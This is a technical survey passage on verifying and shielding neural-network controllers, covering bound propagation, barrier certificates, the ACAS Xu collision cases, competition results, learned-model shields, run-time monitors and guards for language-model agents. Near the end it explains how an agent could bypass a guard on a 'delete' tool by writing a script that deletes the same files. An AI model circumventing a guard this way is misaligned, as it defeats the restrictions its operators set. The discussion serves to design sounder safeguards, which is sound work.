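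Many networks consist of ReLU units, which compute a weighted sum z of their inputs and output max(0, z). For step 2, if l ≤ z ≤ u, with l negative and u positive, the output lies between 0 and u(z − l)/(u − l). These bounds are linear in z, which makes them easy to pass on to the next layer, but they allow outputs that the unit cannot produce. For l = −1 and u = 1, the upper bound at z = 0 is 0.5, while the true output is 0.

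A verifier can remove the gap by treating z < 0 and z ≥ 0 as separate cases, since the unit is exactly linear in each. A network with 300 such units could need 2³⁰⁰ cases. In practice, the sign of z is fixed for many units over a small input box, and a *branch-and-bound* search splits the others only when the proof needs it.

Step 3 can lose much more precision than step 2. Suppose that a trolley is x metres from its mark, with buffers 1.1 metres away on either side. In each period the network outputs a movement u, and the trolley moves to x + u. The network has two ReLU units and computes

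u = −0.5 · max(0, x) + 0.5 · max(0, −x),

which moves the trolley halfway back to the mark. The trolley starts between 0.8 and 1 metre away.

| Period | True positions | Enclosure using separate bounds on x and u |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.1 to 0.125 | −0.225 to 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.05 to 0.063 | −0.45 to 0.563 |
| 5 | 0.025 to 0.031 | −0.731 to 0.788 |
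| 6 | 0.013 to 0.016 | −1.125 to 1.153 |

The bounds on the network's output are exact here, so all the error comes from the addition x + u. The calculation combines the largest x with the largest u, although they never occur together. In each period the enclosure becomes 50% wider, while the true set shrinks to half its width. In period 6 the enclosure reaches the buffers, so the proof fails even though the trolley is less than 2 centimetres from its mark.

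Splitting the initial set helps only a little. Halving its width delays the enclosure from reaching any given width by about log 2/log 1.5 ≈ 1.7 periods, but in a plant with six state variables, halving every side of the box already produces 64 boxes.

Bounding u as a function of x is more effective. If the verifier proves that u lies within e of −0.5x, the next position lies within e of 0.5x, and a set of width w becomes a set of width 0.5w + 2e. With e = 0.02, the width settles at 0.08 metres and the proof succeeds for any horizon. This works because the trolley and its controller shrink differences in position. In a system that amplifies them, even small gaps grow from period to period.

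The tool CROWN-Reach uses this idea (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). It calculates linear bounds on the network and combines them with *Taylor models* of the plant, which are polynomials with an error interval.

### Barrier certificates

*Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, describes finite horizons as a fundamental limit of closed-loop tools that propagate reachable sets, because the errors compound. A *barrier certificate* avoids the problem by considering only one step at a time. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

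- **Initial set:** B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x.
- **Unsafe set:** B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
- **Invariance:** if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0 for every state x′ that can follow x under the network's command.

The system starts in the set where B is at most 0 and can never leave it, so it never becomes unsafe. For a plant in continuous time, the invariance condition can require B to be falling wherever B = 0, which also covers the time between decisions.

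For the trolley, B(x) = x² − 1.1 works. Initially x² is at most 1, and beyond the buffers it is more than 1.21. Each step halves x, which quarters x² and keeps it below 1.1.

Even the crude interval bounds from the table are enough to prove invariance if the verifier treats the two sides of the mark separately. Let b = √1.1 ≈ 1.049. If x lies between 0 and b, then u lies between −b/2 and 0, so x + u lies between −b/2 and b, where B is at most 0. The other side is symmetrical. These bounds failed in period 6 before, but they now prove safety for all time because no error carries over from one period to the next.

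Finding B is the hard part. For complicated plants, researchers often train a second neural network as the certificate. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes how a learner and a verifier alternate.

1. The learner trains B on sample states, with a penalty for every violation of the conditions.
2. The verifier searches the whole state space for a violation, using the full plant model.
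3. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to the samples and trains again.
4. If it proves that no violation exists, B is a valid certificate.

For the trolley, suppose the learner has sampled unsafe positions at 1.2, 1.3 and so on, and proposes B(x) = x² − 1.3. B is positive at all these samples, but the verifier finds x = 1.12, which is beyond the buffer and gives B ≈ −0.05. Once this state is added to the samples, the learner has to replace 1.3 with a smaller number. The final proof doesn't depend on how well the learner was trained, since the verifier checks every state. But the process may never end, and failing to find a certificate doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

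Verification is the bottleneck. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that most methods for neural control barrier certificates assume full knowledge of the system. They also rely heavily on general-purpose logical solvers, whose running time grows exponentially for deep networks.

Recent work uses dedicated network verifiers instead. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to state barrier conditions in a form that such a verifier can check. If the plant model is also a network, an engineer can join the controller, the plant and B into one network. Invariance then becomes an open-loop property of that network, so in this case an open-loop proof implies safety in the loop. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies the linear bounds described above to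 such certificates.

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for open-loop verifiers, includes related problems. One is to prove, using a *Lyapunov function*, that a network keeps a drone stable. A Lyapunov function resembles a barrier certificate but has to decrease over time. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the developers of the verifier α,β-CROWN report that a new technique more than halved the time needed to verify neural Lyapunov functions.

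These problems are still small. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 6 inputs and 275 parameters for the drone problem, and 2 to 6 inputs and up to about 4,000 parameters for another set of neural certificates. The drone problem also replaces the drone's equations with a small network that approximates them, so a proof covers the real equations only if someone also bounds the approximation error.

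### From a table to 45 networks

The best-known test case for these methods is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers discretised the possible encounters and used dynamic programming to find the turning advisory with the best expected outcome for each one. This produced a very large table, which researchers compressed by a factor of 1,000 into neural networks.

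*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes a prototype with 45 networks, each with six layers of 50 ReLU units. The program picks a network according to the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft are at the same altitude. The network takes the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds as input, and outputs one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". Each network has about 13,300 parameters, so the system stores roughly 600,000 in total.

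In 2017, Katz and colleagues used the ACAS Xu networks to test Reluplex, a solver that extends the simplex method for linear inequalities to ReLU units. They checked, among other properties, that the system commands a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Such checks have since become routine. MathWorks has included a worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, in its software since release R2026a.

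None of these open-loop properties says that the aircraft will miss each other. Bak and Tran set out to prove that they do, under assumptions that favour the system:

- The intruder flies straight at a constant speed.
- The aircraft with the system keeps a constant speed and follows every advisory at once, turning at exactly 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.
- The sensors have no error.

An encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range. It ends in a near mid-air collision if they come within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude. If the system fails even in these conditions, the failure cannot be blamed on pilots or sensors.

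### Working backwards from the collisions

Bak and Tran changed the system so that it rounds its inputs before running the network. In the coarsest version, it rounds positions to boxes 500 feet wide, speeds to steps of 100 ft/s and headings to steps of 1.5 degrees. The network then behaves like a table with finitely many entries. A verifier can run a network of any size or type on each entry, without reasoning about individual units.

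The method then works backwards, like the game algorithms for timed automata.

1. It divides the collision states into small sets. The coarsest version has 4 position boxes, 11 and 12 speed ranges, 240 headings, 5 possible last advisories and 2 kinds of vertical motion, or 1,267,200 sets in total.
2. For each set, it calculates exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. This is a matrix multiplication, because the motion is linear while the advisory stays the same.
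3. It runs the networks on all the rounded states in that earlier set and keeps the states for which they give the required advisory.
4. It repeats this from the remaining states. If none remain, no encounter can end in that collision set. If it gets back to an aircraft outside the system's range, it has found a collision course.

A collision course found in the rounded system might not exist in the original system, so the program replays it without rounding. If the original system avoids the collision, the program halves the rounding steps and tries again. The program found real collision courses for the original networks, usually in less than a minute.

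| Encounter | Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing paths | 140 | 1,113 | The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but they still come within 309 feet |
| Intruder from behind | 114 | 1,100 | The system turns the aircraft back into the path of an intruder that would have missed it |
| Different altitudes | 964 | 1,198 | The system keeps turning right until the end, and they pass 498.5 feet apart |
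| Slow intruder | 111 | 390 | Late in the encounter, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right |

These cases differ in seriousness. The third is only 1.5 feet inside the 500-foot limit. In the first, the slow aircraft might have escaped if the system had a longer range. In the second, the safety system itself causes the collision. An evaluation that only compares total collisions with and without the system could miss this, because a system that prevents many collisions can still cause a few.

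The fourth case probably results from how the system represents angles. The advisory changes suddenly when the direction to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees. These two values are the same physical direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

Random simulation would be a poor way to find such cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations for each kind of vertical motion. A batch contained 17 collisions on average when the aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when they were at different altitudes, so about 93% of the different-altitude batches would contain none. In every collision the simulations found, the aircraft with the system was flying at 452 ft/s or less, whereas the backward search found a collision at 964 ft/s.

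Bak and Tran obtained a safety proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million collision sets, but it applies only to a system that rounds positions to 250 feet and velocities to 50 ft/s. It also checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 ft/s can cross the 1,000-foot collision zone in about 0.4 seconds, so they might enter and leave it between checks. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

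Replacing a table with a network saves memory, but any assurance about the table no longer applies. The network may differ from the table at some entries, and it also produces outputs for all the inputs in between. Bak and Tran don't report what the original table would have done in the four encounters, so it is unclear how many of the failures the compression caused. For certification, they propose keeping the rounding step in the finished system, which usually reduces performance slightly. The network would then again be a compact way of storing a table, and the proof would cover what the aircraft runs.

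### What the tools can verify in 2026

ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition for verification tools, has a category for plants with neural-network controllers. In July 2026, four tools attempted 12 problems. Sasaki and colleagues describe the networks as fairly simple, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The table shows six of the problems.

| Problem | State variables | Horizon | Decisions | Result |
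|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 50 | all four tools verified it |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s | 30 | two tools verified it |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 50 | two tools verified it |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | 20 | three tools found violations |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 10 s | 500 | one tool verified part of the initial set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | one tool verified part of the initial set |

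The number of state variables doesn't predict the difficulty. The cart has only four, but its network makes a decision every 0.02 seconds, and each decision adds to the error. The docking problem has a simple plant but a nonlinear safety condition, and the tools' enclosures became too large to prove safety even though simulated runs looked safe.

Shrinking the initial set can make a result look stronger than it is. The tool CORA verified the cart after reducing every side of the initial box to 40% of its length, which leaves 2.6% of the volume. For the quadrotor, JuliaReach succeeded only with sides 100 times shorter in six dimensions. Covering the original set would take 10¹² such boxes and, at 10 seconds each, about 300,000 years. CROWN-Reach verified the full set in 58 minutes by splitting it into 1,024 boxes, and CORA needed 33 seconds.

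The training method can make a network much easier to verify. The navigation problem has two networks of the same size, one trained on sets of states and the other on single points. CORA verified the set-trained network in 2.3 seconds and the other in 412 seconds.

A closed-loop proof also holds only for the decision period in the model. In a pendulum-balancing problem, three tools verified the network when it chose a command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, can only model a network that responds continuously, and under that assumption the same network violates the specification, even though it reacts faster.

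For a second collision-avoidance system, which handles climbing and descending, what can be proved depends on the pilot's choices. Five of the nine advisories let the pilot choose from three accelerations. The tools verify two of the four initial descent rates if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but only one is safe if the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together. Both results assume a fixed way of choosing, whereas the specification requires safety for all choices.

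Sasaki and colleagues report that the sets of verified, falsified and unknown cases hardly changed from 2025 to 2026, although JuliaReach became considerably faster.

Open-loop verifiers work with far larger networks than closed-loop ones do. VNN-COMP 2026 had 30 sets of problems with 3,618 questions in total, and its largest network has 138 million parameters. The tools are less capable than this size suggests, because some of the questions about that network concern changes to a single pixel. Even so, no closed-loop problem in ARCH-COMP uses a network close to that size.

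A proof by a verifier is also only as reliable as the verifier. α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition, and vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding tool, came second. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a right one, but the organisers generally don't know the correct answers in advance, so they find out that a tool has wrongly claimed a proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample.

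Rounding errors can also mean that a safety proof doesn't hold for the program that actually runs. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, while a computer runs the network with limited precision. An input close to the limit can therefore be unsafe on the machine even though it was proved safe. Bak and Tran's method avoids this problem for the network because it runs the network instead of reasoning about it.

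### Prove the network or shield it?

Both approaches need a plant model that includes everything the real plant can do. Synthesising a shield requires the effects of every action the shield may permit, in every state it treats as safe. Closed-loop verification requires only the effects of the actions this network chooses, starting from the given initial states. This can make a proof possible where synthesising a shield would take too long. For the quadrotor, which has 12 state variables, synthesising a shield on a grid with even 10 cells per variable would involve 10¹² cells.

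The proof covers only a certain set of states. If a gust of wind pushes the quadrotor outside that set, the guarantee no longer holds. A shield still works there if the new state is in its winning region.

When the network is slow, a shield is the better option for timing because only the shield has to meet the deadlines. Without one, the network itself has to meet every deadline that the proof assumes, so the engineer also needs a bound on its worst-case execution time. Getting that bound is realistic for networks as small as those in ARCH-COMP.

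Retraining doesn't affect a shield, but the verifier has to redo a proof based on reachable sets after any change to the network's weights. With a barrier certificate, only the invariance condition depends on the controller. If the retrained network moved the trolley between 40% and 60% of the way back, the same B would still work, and the verifier would only have to recheck that condition. For an agent that keeps learning during operation, even that check would be too slow, so a shield is more practical.

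A verified network runs without a shield's interference, but the engineer may have compromised on its design to get the proof, by choosing a smaller network, rounding its inputs or training it to be easy to verify. The competition results don't directly compare these compromises with a shield's interference on the same plant. If verification ends with "unknown", the engineer has no guarantee, whereas a strict shield may be inconvenient but still protects the plant.

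*Vancomycert* describes VerSAILLE, a method that combines theorem proving with neural network verification. It starts from a *control envelope*, a set of permitted actions for each state. An engineer proves in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, that any controller within the envelope keeps the plant safe for unlimited time. VerSAILLE then turns the envelope into an open-loop specification, and a network verifier checks that the network always stays within the envelope. The method has been demonstrated on aircraft collision avoidance.

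Like a shield, this kind of envelope specifies which actions are permitted. If the check succeeds, a shield enforcing the envelope would never intervene, so the engineer can leave it out. After retraining, only the network check has to run again, because the proof about the plant remains valid. If the check fails for some states, the engineer can keep the shield for those states or switch to a baseline controller before the plant reaches them.

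## What can be promised when the environment has no adequate model?

Shields and closed-loop proofs both depend on a plant model. Könighofer (2026), in *Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding*, calls the availability of an accurate world model the central assumption of shielding, and Alshiekh and colleagues called the need for a model the main downside of their method. The robot arm's model fits in a six-row table, but nobody can write such a table for a hospital ward or the internet.

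### Three reasons for a large state space

| Situation | Example | What an engineer can still prove |
|---|---|---|
| The network is large, but the modelled plant is small | a deep network playing *Seaquest* under a shield that reads depth, oxygen and divers | safety in the model, because the shield treats the network as a black box |
| The plant is large, but its rules are known | ten cars with more than 10³² combinations of speeds and distances | safety in the model, if the problem splits into parts or has better coordinates |
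| Nobody has listed the relevant states | a household robot among unfamiliar people and objects | rules about the robot's own commands, but not what the commands lead to |

A faster computer or a better algorithm can help with the ten cars, but not with a state that nobody has listed, because the solver never receives that state as input. However long UPPAAL TIGA ran, its strategy for the robot arm would still not cover the second person, who is missing from the model.

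Many real cases lie between the last two rows. An engineer may know the system's states but not the probabilities or delays of the transitions between them, or may have little more than recordings of the system.

### Learning a model from recorded runs

Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) let an agent explore an unknown environment and built its shield from a model learned from that exploration, in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*. The model is a *Markov decision process*, in which each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The method repeats five steps.

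1. The agent trains for 1,000 episodes under the current shield. The initial shield allows every action.
2. The program removes everything from the recordings that doesn't matter for safety. In the experiments, which used grids with pits, it kept the type of ground and the directions of neighbouring pits, and dropped the agent's coordinates.
3. An algorithm called IOALERGIA arranges the recordings in a tree, where episodes share a branch for as long as they agree. It then merges nodes if their continuations don't differ significantly, and turns the observed frequencies into probabilities.
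4. For each action, a model checker calculates the highest probability of staying safe over the next two steps.
5. The new shield blocks an action if this probability is less than 95% of the best action's.

The model contains no information about actions that the agent has never tried in a given state. During training, the program treats them as harmless, since a shield that blocked them would prevent exploration. For the final shield, Tappler and colleagues propose treating them as unsafe.

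The experiments used 24 grids of three types, with 30 rounds of training and 30 repetitions. On slippery tiles, the agent sometimes moved in a different direction from the one it chose. In one type, the direct route ran over slippery tiles next to pits. In the fourth-smallest grid of this type and all larger ones, shielded agents did better on average than unshielded agents. In the fourth-smallest, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents took about twice as long. In the largest grid with walls, shielded agents reached the goal reliably after about 18,000 episodes, while unshielded agents still failed to do so after 30,000. In the eight grids where the pits were farther from the best route, the shield made hardly any difference.

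The shielded agents still fell into pits, and did so consistently at the start of training. Tappler and colleagues explain that an agent has to experience some violations before the program can learn what is unsafe. In the largest grid with pits beside the direct route, the number of violations varied widely between repetitions until the end of training, perhaps because some learned models lacked relevant information.

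The shield also permits some known risks. Even when the best action carries no risk, another action with a 5% risk of a fall can pass the test. The shield doesn't track risks already taken, so an agent can take ten such risks, which gives it a 40% chance of at least one fall.

A person also has to decide which observations matter for safety. If a pit were dangerous only at night and the program dropped the time from the recordings, more data would make the model's average over day and night more precise, but the model would still not distinguish night from day.

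### Bounds from data

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes more knowledge. The engineer knows which states can follow each action, but not how likely each one is. The program estimates these probabilities by counting outcomes while the agent trains, and updates the shield as the estimates improve.

One of their estimators gives *probably approximately correct* bounds, which are intervals that contain the true values with a stated probability. After n tries of an action, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true probability of an outcome within

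ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of its observed frequency, except with probability δ. For all the intervals to hold together, the program divides the total permitted error among the transitions. With 1,000 transitions and a total error of 1%, δ is 0.00001. An accuracy of 5 percentage points then takes about 2,400 tries of every action in every state, and an accuracy of 1 point takes about 61,000.

The shield can use these intervals cautiously or optimistically. If a 20% risk is acceptable and the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30%, a cautious shield uses the upper bound and blocks the action, which may prevent the agent from ever collecting the data that would narrow the interval. An optimistic shield uses the lower bound and allows the action, although the true risk may be 30%.

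Brorholt and colleagues assume that the environment doesn't change. If a floor becomes more slippery after training, the old counts give a narrow interval around the wrong probability. The intervals also can't cover any outcome missing from the engineer's list.

*Conformal prediction* requires only recorded measurements of a quantity, not a list of states. Suppose an engineer has timed 999 people getting from the light curtain to within reach of the arm. If the next person comes from the same population, their time is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The probability that it is shorter than the tenth-shortest recorded time is therefore at most 10/1,000, or 1%. The engineer can use that tenth-shortest time in place of the 5 in the model.

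With n recordings and a permitted error α, the limit is the k-th shortest time, where k = α(n + 1), rounded down. This holds for any distribution of walking times, provided the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that the order of the recordings and the new case carries no information.

That condition is easy to break. If the controller starts braking later, people may notice that the arm keeps moving and hurry past it, so the old recordings no longer describe their behaviour. The 1% bound is also an average over everybody, so if one person in 200 runs, the arm could fail to stop in time for every runner and still meet the bound.

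Low error rates also need a lot of data. For an error rate of one in a million, k is 0 and gives no limit until the engineer has 999,999 recordings. Even a bound of one in a million would be weaker than the proof for the original model.

### Learning the clocks

None of these methods produces a timed automaton, which a timed shield would need. Tappler and colleagues left building shields from learned timed automata to future work, and it seems that nobody has yet published a case of using such an automaton to shield a learned agent.

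Learning a timed automaton is harder than learning a finite-state machine. *Learning Deterministic Multi-Clock Timed Automata* (2024) explains that the algorithm has to work out how many clocks there are and which edges reset them. An observer of the robot arm can see that the curtain tripped and when the arm stopped, but not which events started clocks x and y.

*Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2026) simplifies the problem by using *real-time automata*, which have a single clock that restarts at every step. Its algorithm learns one such automaton for each component while observing only the whole system. When the algorithm finishes, the learned network has exactly the same timed behaviour as the target. It finished within its limits on 213 of 240 randomly generated systems and on all six case studies.

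An exact result like this requires a way to check whether the learned model is complete. Dengler, Apel and Hermanns (2025) note in *Automata Learning* that practitioners usually replace a perfect check with a set of tests. These tests can prove that a model without timing is complete, but only if someone supplies an upper limit on the number of missing states, and the number of tests needed grows exponentially with that limit. For an environment whose states nobody has listed, the limit would be a guess.

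Dengler and colleagues study machines whose delays vary at random, and their program samples every transition k times. The probability that the observed distribution of a delay differs from the true one by more than ε anywhere is at most

2e^(−2kε²).

An accuracy of 0.01 at 99% confidence takes about 26,500 samples per transition. Even then, up to 1% of all delays could be longer than the longest one in the sample. The robot-arm game needs the invariant y ≤ 2, an upper limit on how long any stop takes. Samples alone can't establish such a limit, so it has to come from an argument about how the brake works.

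Learned timed models can also help people understand a controller. In *Learning Symbolic Timed Models From Concrete Timed Data*, Dierl, Howar and colleagues (2023) learned a timed automaton of a conveyor-belt controller that had been trained by reinforcement learning. The automaton doesn't describe the plant, so it can't show which commands are safe.

### Rebuilding the game during operation

If no complete model is available, an engineer can begin with a partial one and correct it as the system runs. Lehmann, Rogalla and colleagues (2021) did this for a flexible medical needle in *Online Strategy Synthesis for Safe and Optimized Control of Steerable Needles*. The needle's slanted tip makes it follow a curve through soft tissue, and doctors can't fully predict that curve or know the position of every obstacle beforehand.

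1. UPPAAL Stratego looks for a sequence of pushes and rotations that reaches the target and avoids all known critical regions, such as organs. The model represents these regions as spheres.
2. The robot carries out the plan while sensors measure the needle's position and the force on its tip.
3. If the force rises too much, the tip is pressing against tissue that it hasn't yet pierced. The robot stops, the program adds a new sphere to the model, and the robot pulls the needle back along its own path.
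4. If the needle strays too far from the plan, the robot stops and the program calculates a new curve from the measured positions.
5. The program then synthesises a new plan from the current position.

The timed game in step 1 has only one player, the controller, and does not model the tissue as an opponent. Instead, the program replans when something unexpected happens. This keeps the game small, but safety then depends on detecting each unexpected event in time.

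A later paper gives a safety proof. Lehmann, Rogalla and colleagues (2025), in *A provably safe controller for the needle-steering problem using online strategy synthesis*, prove that the needle never enters a critical region under these conditions:

- The force sensor detects every critical region before the needle pierces it.
- The engineer has chosen safe values for the radius of new spheres and for the permitted deviation.
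- The program can calculate the needle's new curve accurately enough.
- The surroundings don't change suddenly while the program computes a new plan.

The theorem therefore requires knowledge of how tissue behaves just before it tears, but not a map of the organs. The researchers measured some of the parameters with a real needle in gelatin, which they acknowledge is not human tissue.

Safety doesn't guarantee that the needle reaches its target. In the 2021 experiments, which also used virtual obstacles, the needle reached it in 88% of runs based on randomly generated paths and 68% of runs based on measured ones. In the 2025 simulations of a needle moving through a tunnel of obstacles, the target became unreachable in 60 of 180 runs. The safety zones around newly found obstacles can overlap and block safe paths.

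The 2021 paper states without proof that the search always ends, but the 2025 paper shows that the program can loop forever if the needle keeps straying from its plan. A real installation therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts.

### How early must a monitor react?

A run-time monitor checks whether the real system meets the assumptions behind a proof. Detecting a broken assumption is useful only if a safe action is still possible.

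For the needle, the tissue deforms over 5 to 6 millimetres before it tears, and the sensors can be wrong by up to 3 millimetres, which leaves 2 millimetres in the worst case. At 5 millimetres per second, the robot has 0.4 seconds to detect the rising force and stop. This is feasible because the sensors deliver a reading every 6.7 milliseconds. If the monitor waits for five more high readings to rule out noise, the needle advances another 0.17 millimetres.

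Computing a new plan took up to 7 seconds in the 2021 experiments. A needle that kept moving for 7 seconds would travel 35 millimetres. The robot therefore has to stop before it replans, which works because a stationary needle is safe.

In general, the warning distance must cover the stopping distance, calculated as for the vehicle driving towards a wall, plus the sensor error e. For a system that doesn't accelerate before it brakes, this gives

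e + v(P + d) + v²/(2b).

If the warning sign appears later than this, the monitor will record the accident without preventing it.

The robot arm needs a similar margin in time. Its proof assumes the brake stops the arm within 2 time units. Suppose the controller brakes at x = 3 from speed 3, and a separate emergency brake can stop the arm within 1 time unit. A monitor that waits the full 2 time units detects a worn brake only at x = 5, and the emergency brake may then not stop the arm until x = 6.

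A better monitor checks the speed after 0.5 time units of braking. The slowest brake that the model allows would have reduced it to 2.25, but a worn brake that needs 2.5 time units to stop the arm leaves it at 2.4. The emergency brake can then stop the arm by x = 4.5. Detecting the fault this early requires a speed sensor accurate enough to distinguish 2.4 from 2.25.

### When the state comes from a camera

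A force sensor measures something close to the hazard. With a camera, another neural network has to infer the plant's state from an image, and that network's errors can cause even a correct shield to fail. Nobody has a precise specification of all the images that show a person near a robot arm, so the usual verification methods don't apply directly.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, studied an experimental system that guides aircraft along taxiways. A network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. The researchers replaced the camera and the network with a table of error probabilities, obtained by running the network on a representative set of images. They then analysed the whole system with a probabilistic model checker.

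Suppose the aircraft is left of the line in 1,000 test images, and the network outputs "left" for 950 of them, "centre" for 40 and "right" for 10. Whenever the modelled aircraft is on the left, the controller receives these outputs with probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. Three probabilities for each position replace millions of pixels, so the model checker can calculate how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway.

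The calculation's accuracy depends on the images and on the assumption about how errors follow one another. Suppose five wrong answers in a row would take the aircraft off the taxiway. With a 5% error rate and independent errors, the probability of five wrong answers for a given sequence of five images would be 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. But successive images are almost identical, so a shadow that causes the first error may cause the next four as well, and the probability could be close to 5%.

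The study also added a run-time guard that flags images the network is likely to get wrong. The guard helps if it reacts while there is still taxiway left and the aircraft can brake when it has no reliable estimate. The guard can also miss errors, so it doesn't turn the error probabilities into a proof.

### Rules that need no model of the environment

Some rules concern only the commands an agent sends. Bloem and colleagues' light-switch shield enforced one such rule, that the light stay on for between 1 and 5 time units. The shield needed a clock and control of the switch, but no model of the room.

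Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (2025), extend such rules from true-or-false signals to numbers and other data. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes how signals may change from step to step, and the "theory" supplies facts about the data, such as arithmetic. One of their examples has two rules for an input x and an output y:

- If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9.
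- If x is 10 or more, the current y must not be greater than x.

Suppose x is 5 in one step and 10 in the next. The rules then require y to be above 9 and at most 10, so 10 is the only permitted whole number. If the learned controller outputs 11, the shield replaces it with 10.

Because x and y can take infinitely many values, the program replaces each comparison, such as x < 10, with a true-or-false variable and adds constraints that describe which combinations of true and false are possible. An ordinary synthesis tool solves the resulting finite game, and a logical solver turns the tool's answer into a number. The solver can also choose the permitted number closest to the one the controller proposed.

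Rodríguez and colleagues prove that the combined system satisfies the specification with any external controller, provided that the theory is decidable for a certain class of formulas and a shield exists for the specification. On 13 specifications, producing the final output took 0.157 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.557 for an earlier method, but these measurements do not establish worst-case bounds.

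The environment may send any input in this game, including unexpected ones, but the proof covers only the rules as written. The shield can enforce "Send the brake command by x = 3" without a model of the brake, because the rule concerns only the command. "Be at rest by x = 5" concerns the command's effect, so to enforce it the engineer has to include the brake's behaviour in the specification, which again requires a plant model.

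### Agents built on language models

The same distinction applies to general-purpose agents, in which a language model chooses actions such as running code, sending emails or editing files. Nobody has listed all the states of the computers and people such an agent can affect, but the agent usually acts through a limited set of software tools, and a guard can check every call to them.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for such checks. Each rule specifies its trigger, the conditions to test, and what to do if they hold, such as stopping the action or asking the user. In the paper's tests, the rules prevented unsafe actions in more than 90% of cases for agents that run code, and in all cases for simulated household robots.

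The remaining cases show that the guard can enforce every rule reliably and still allow a harmful action that no rule describes. When a language model wrote the rules for the household robots, those rules identified only about 71% of the dangerous actions.

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) turns a user's safety requirements into a formal specification and generates a program that decides which actions to allow. Before the agent starts, the system proves that the program meets the specification, and it then uses the program to check each action the agent proposes. The proof doesn't establish that the specification expresses what the user wanted, or what an allowed action will do to the outside world.

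Even a simple rule can cover less than it seems to. Suppose a guard blocks every call to the "delete" tool for files outside one folder. If the agent may also run scripts, it can write one that deletes the same files, and the guard will allow it because calls to "run script" are permitted. The engineer has to make every route to the files pass through a check, for example by restricting access in the operating system. The guarantee then depends on the operating system and on a complete list of routes, but not on a model of the agent.

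This approach works well for time limits on an agent's own actions. A timed automaton with a counter can ensure that at least a minute passes between two payments, or that the agent sends no more than ten emails an hour. A guard can also send a standard reply if the agent hasn't answered within a minute. None of these rules checks whether a payment goes to the right person or whether an email is true.

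### The argument over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees about consequences as well. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a framework with three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

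This has the same structure as controller synthesis, but the plant model covers much more of the world. The case for it starts from the limits of testing, which covers only a finite number of situations. A highly capable system may meet new ones or behave differently when tested. A proof covers every situation in the model, and other people can check it without trusting the system or its developer. They can also inspect and criticise the assumptions, which are explicit in the world model.

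Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. An engineer can prove that a program sorts a list because both are fully defined, but no comparable definition exists for a human body or a society. Even with perfect physical laws, a prediction would require measuring the starting conditions in more detail than anyone can. He expects strong guarantees to remain unattainable for the most worrying threats, such as engineered diseases.

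The specification is another obstacle. "Nobody is within reach while the arm is moving" is precise enough for a solver, but "the agent doesn't manipulate the user" would require an agreed definition of manipulation and a model of how people form beliefs.

A world model can express uncertainty by allowing many outcomes, as the robot-arm model does when it lets people enter at any moment after x = 5. A proof then covers all these outcomes. However, each additional outcome gives the environment another move in the game. If the model allows everything a person might do after reading an email, some of those reactions will be harmful, and the only provably safe strategy may be to send no emails.

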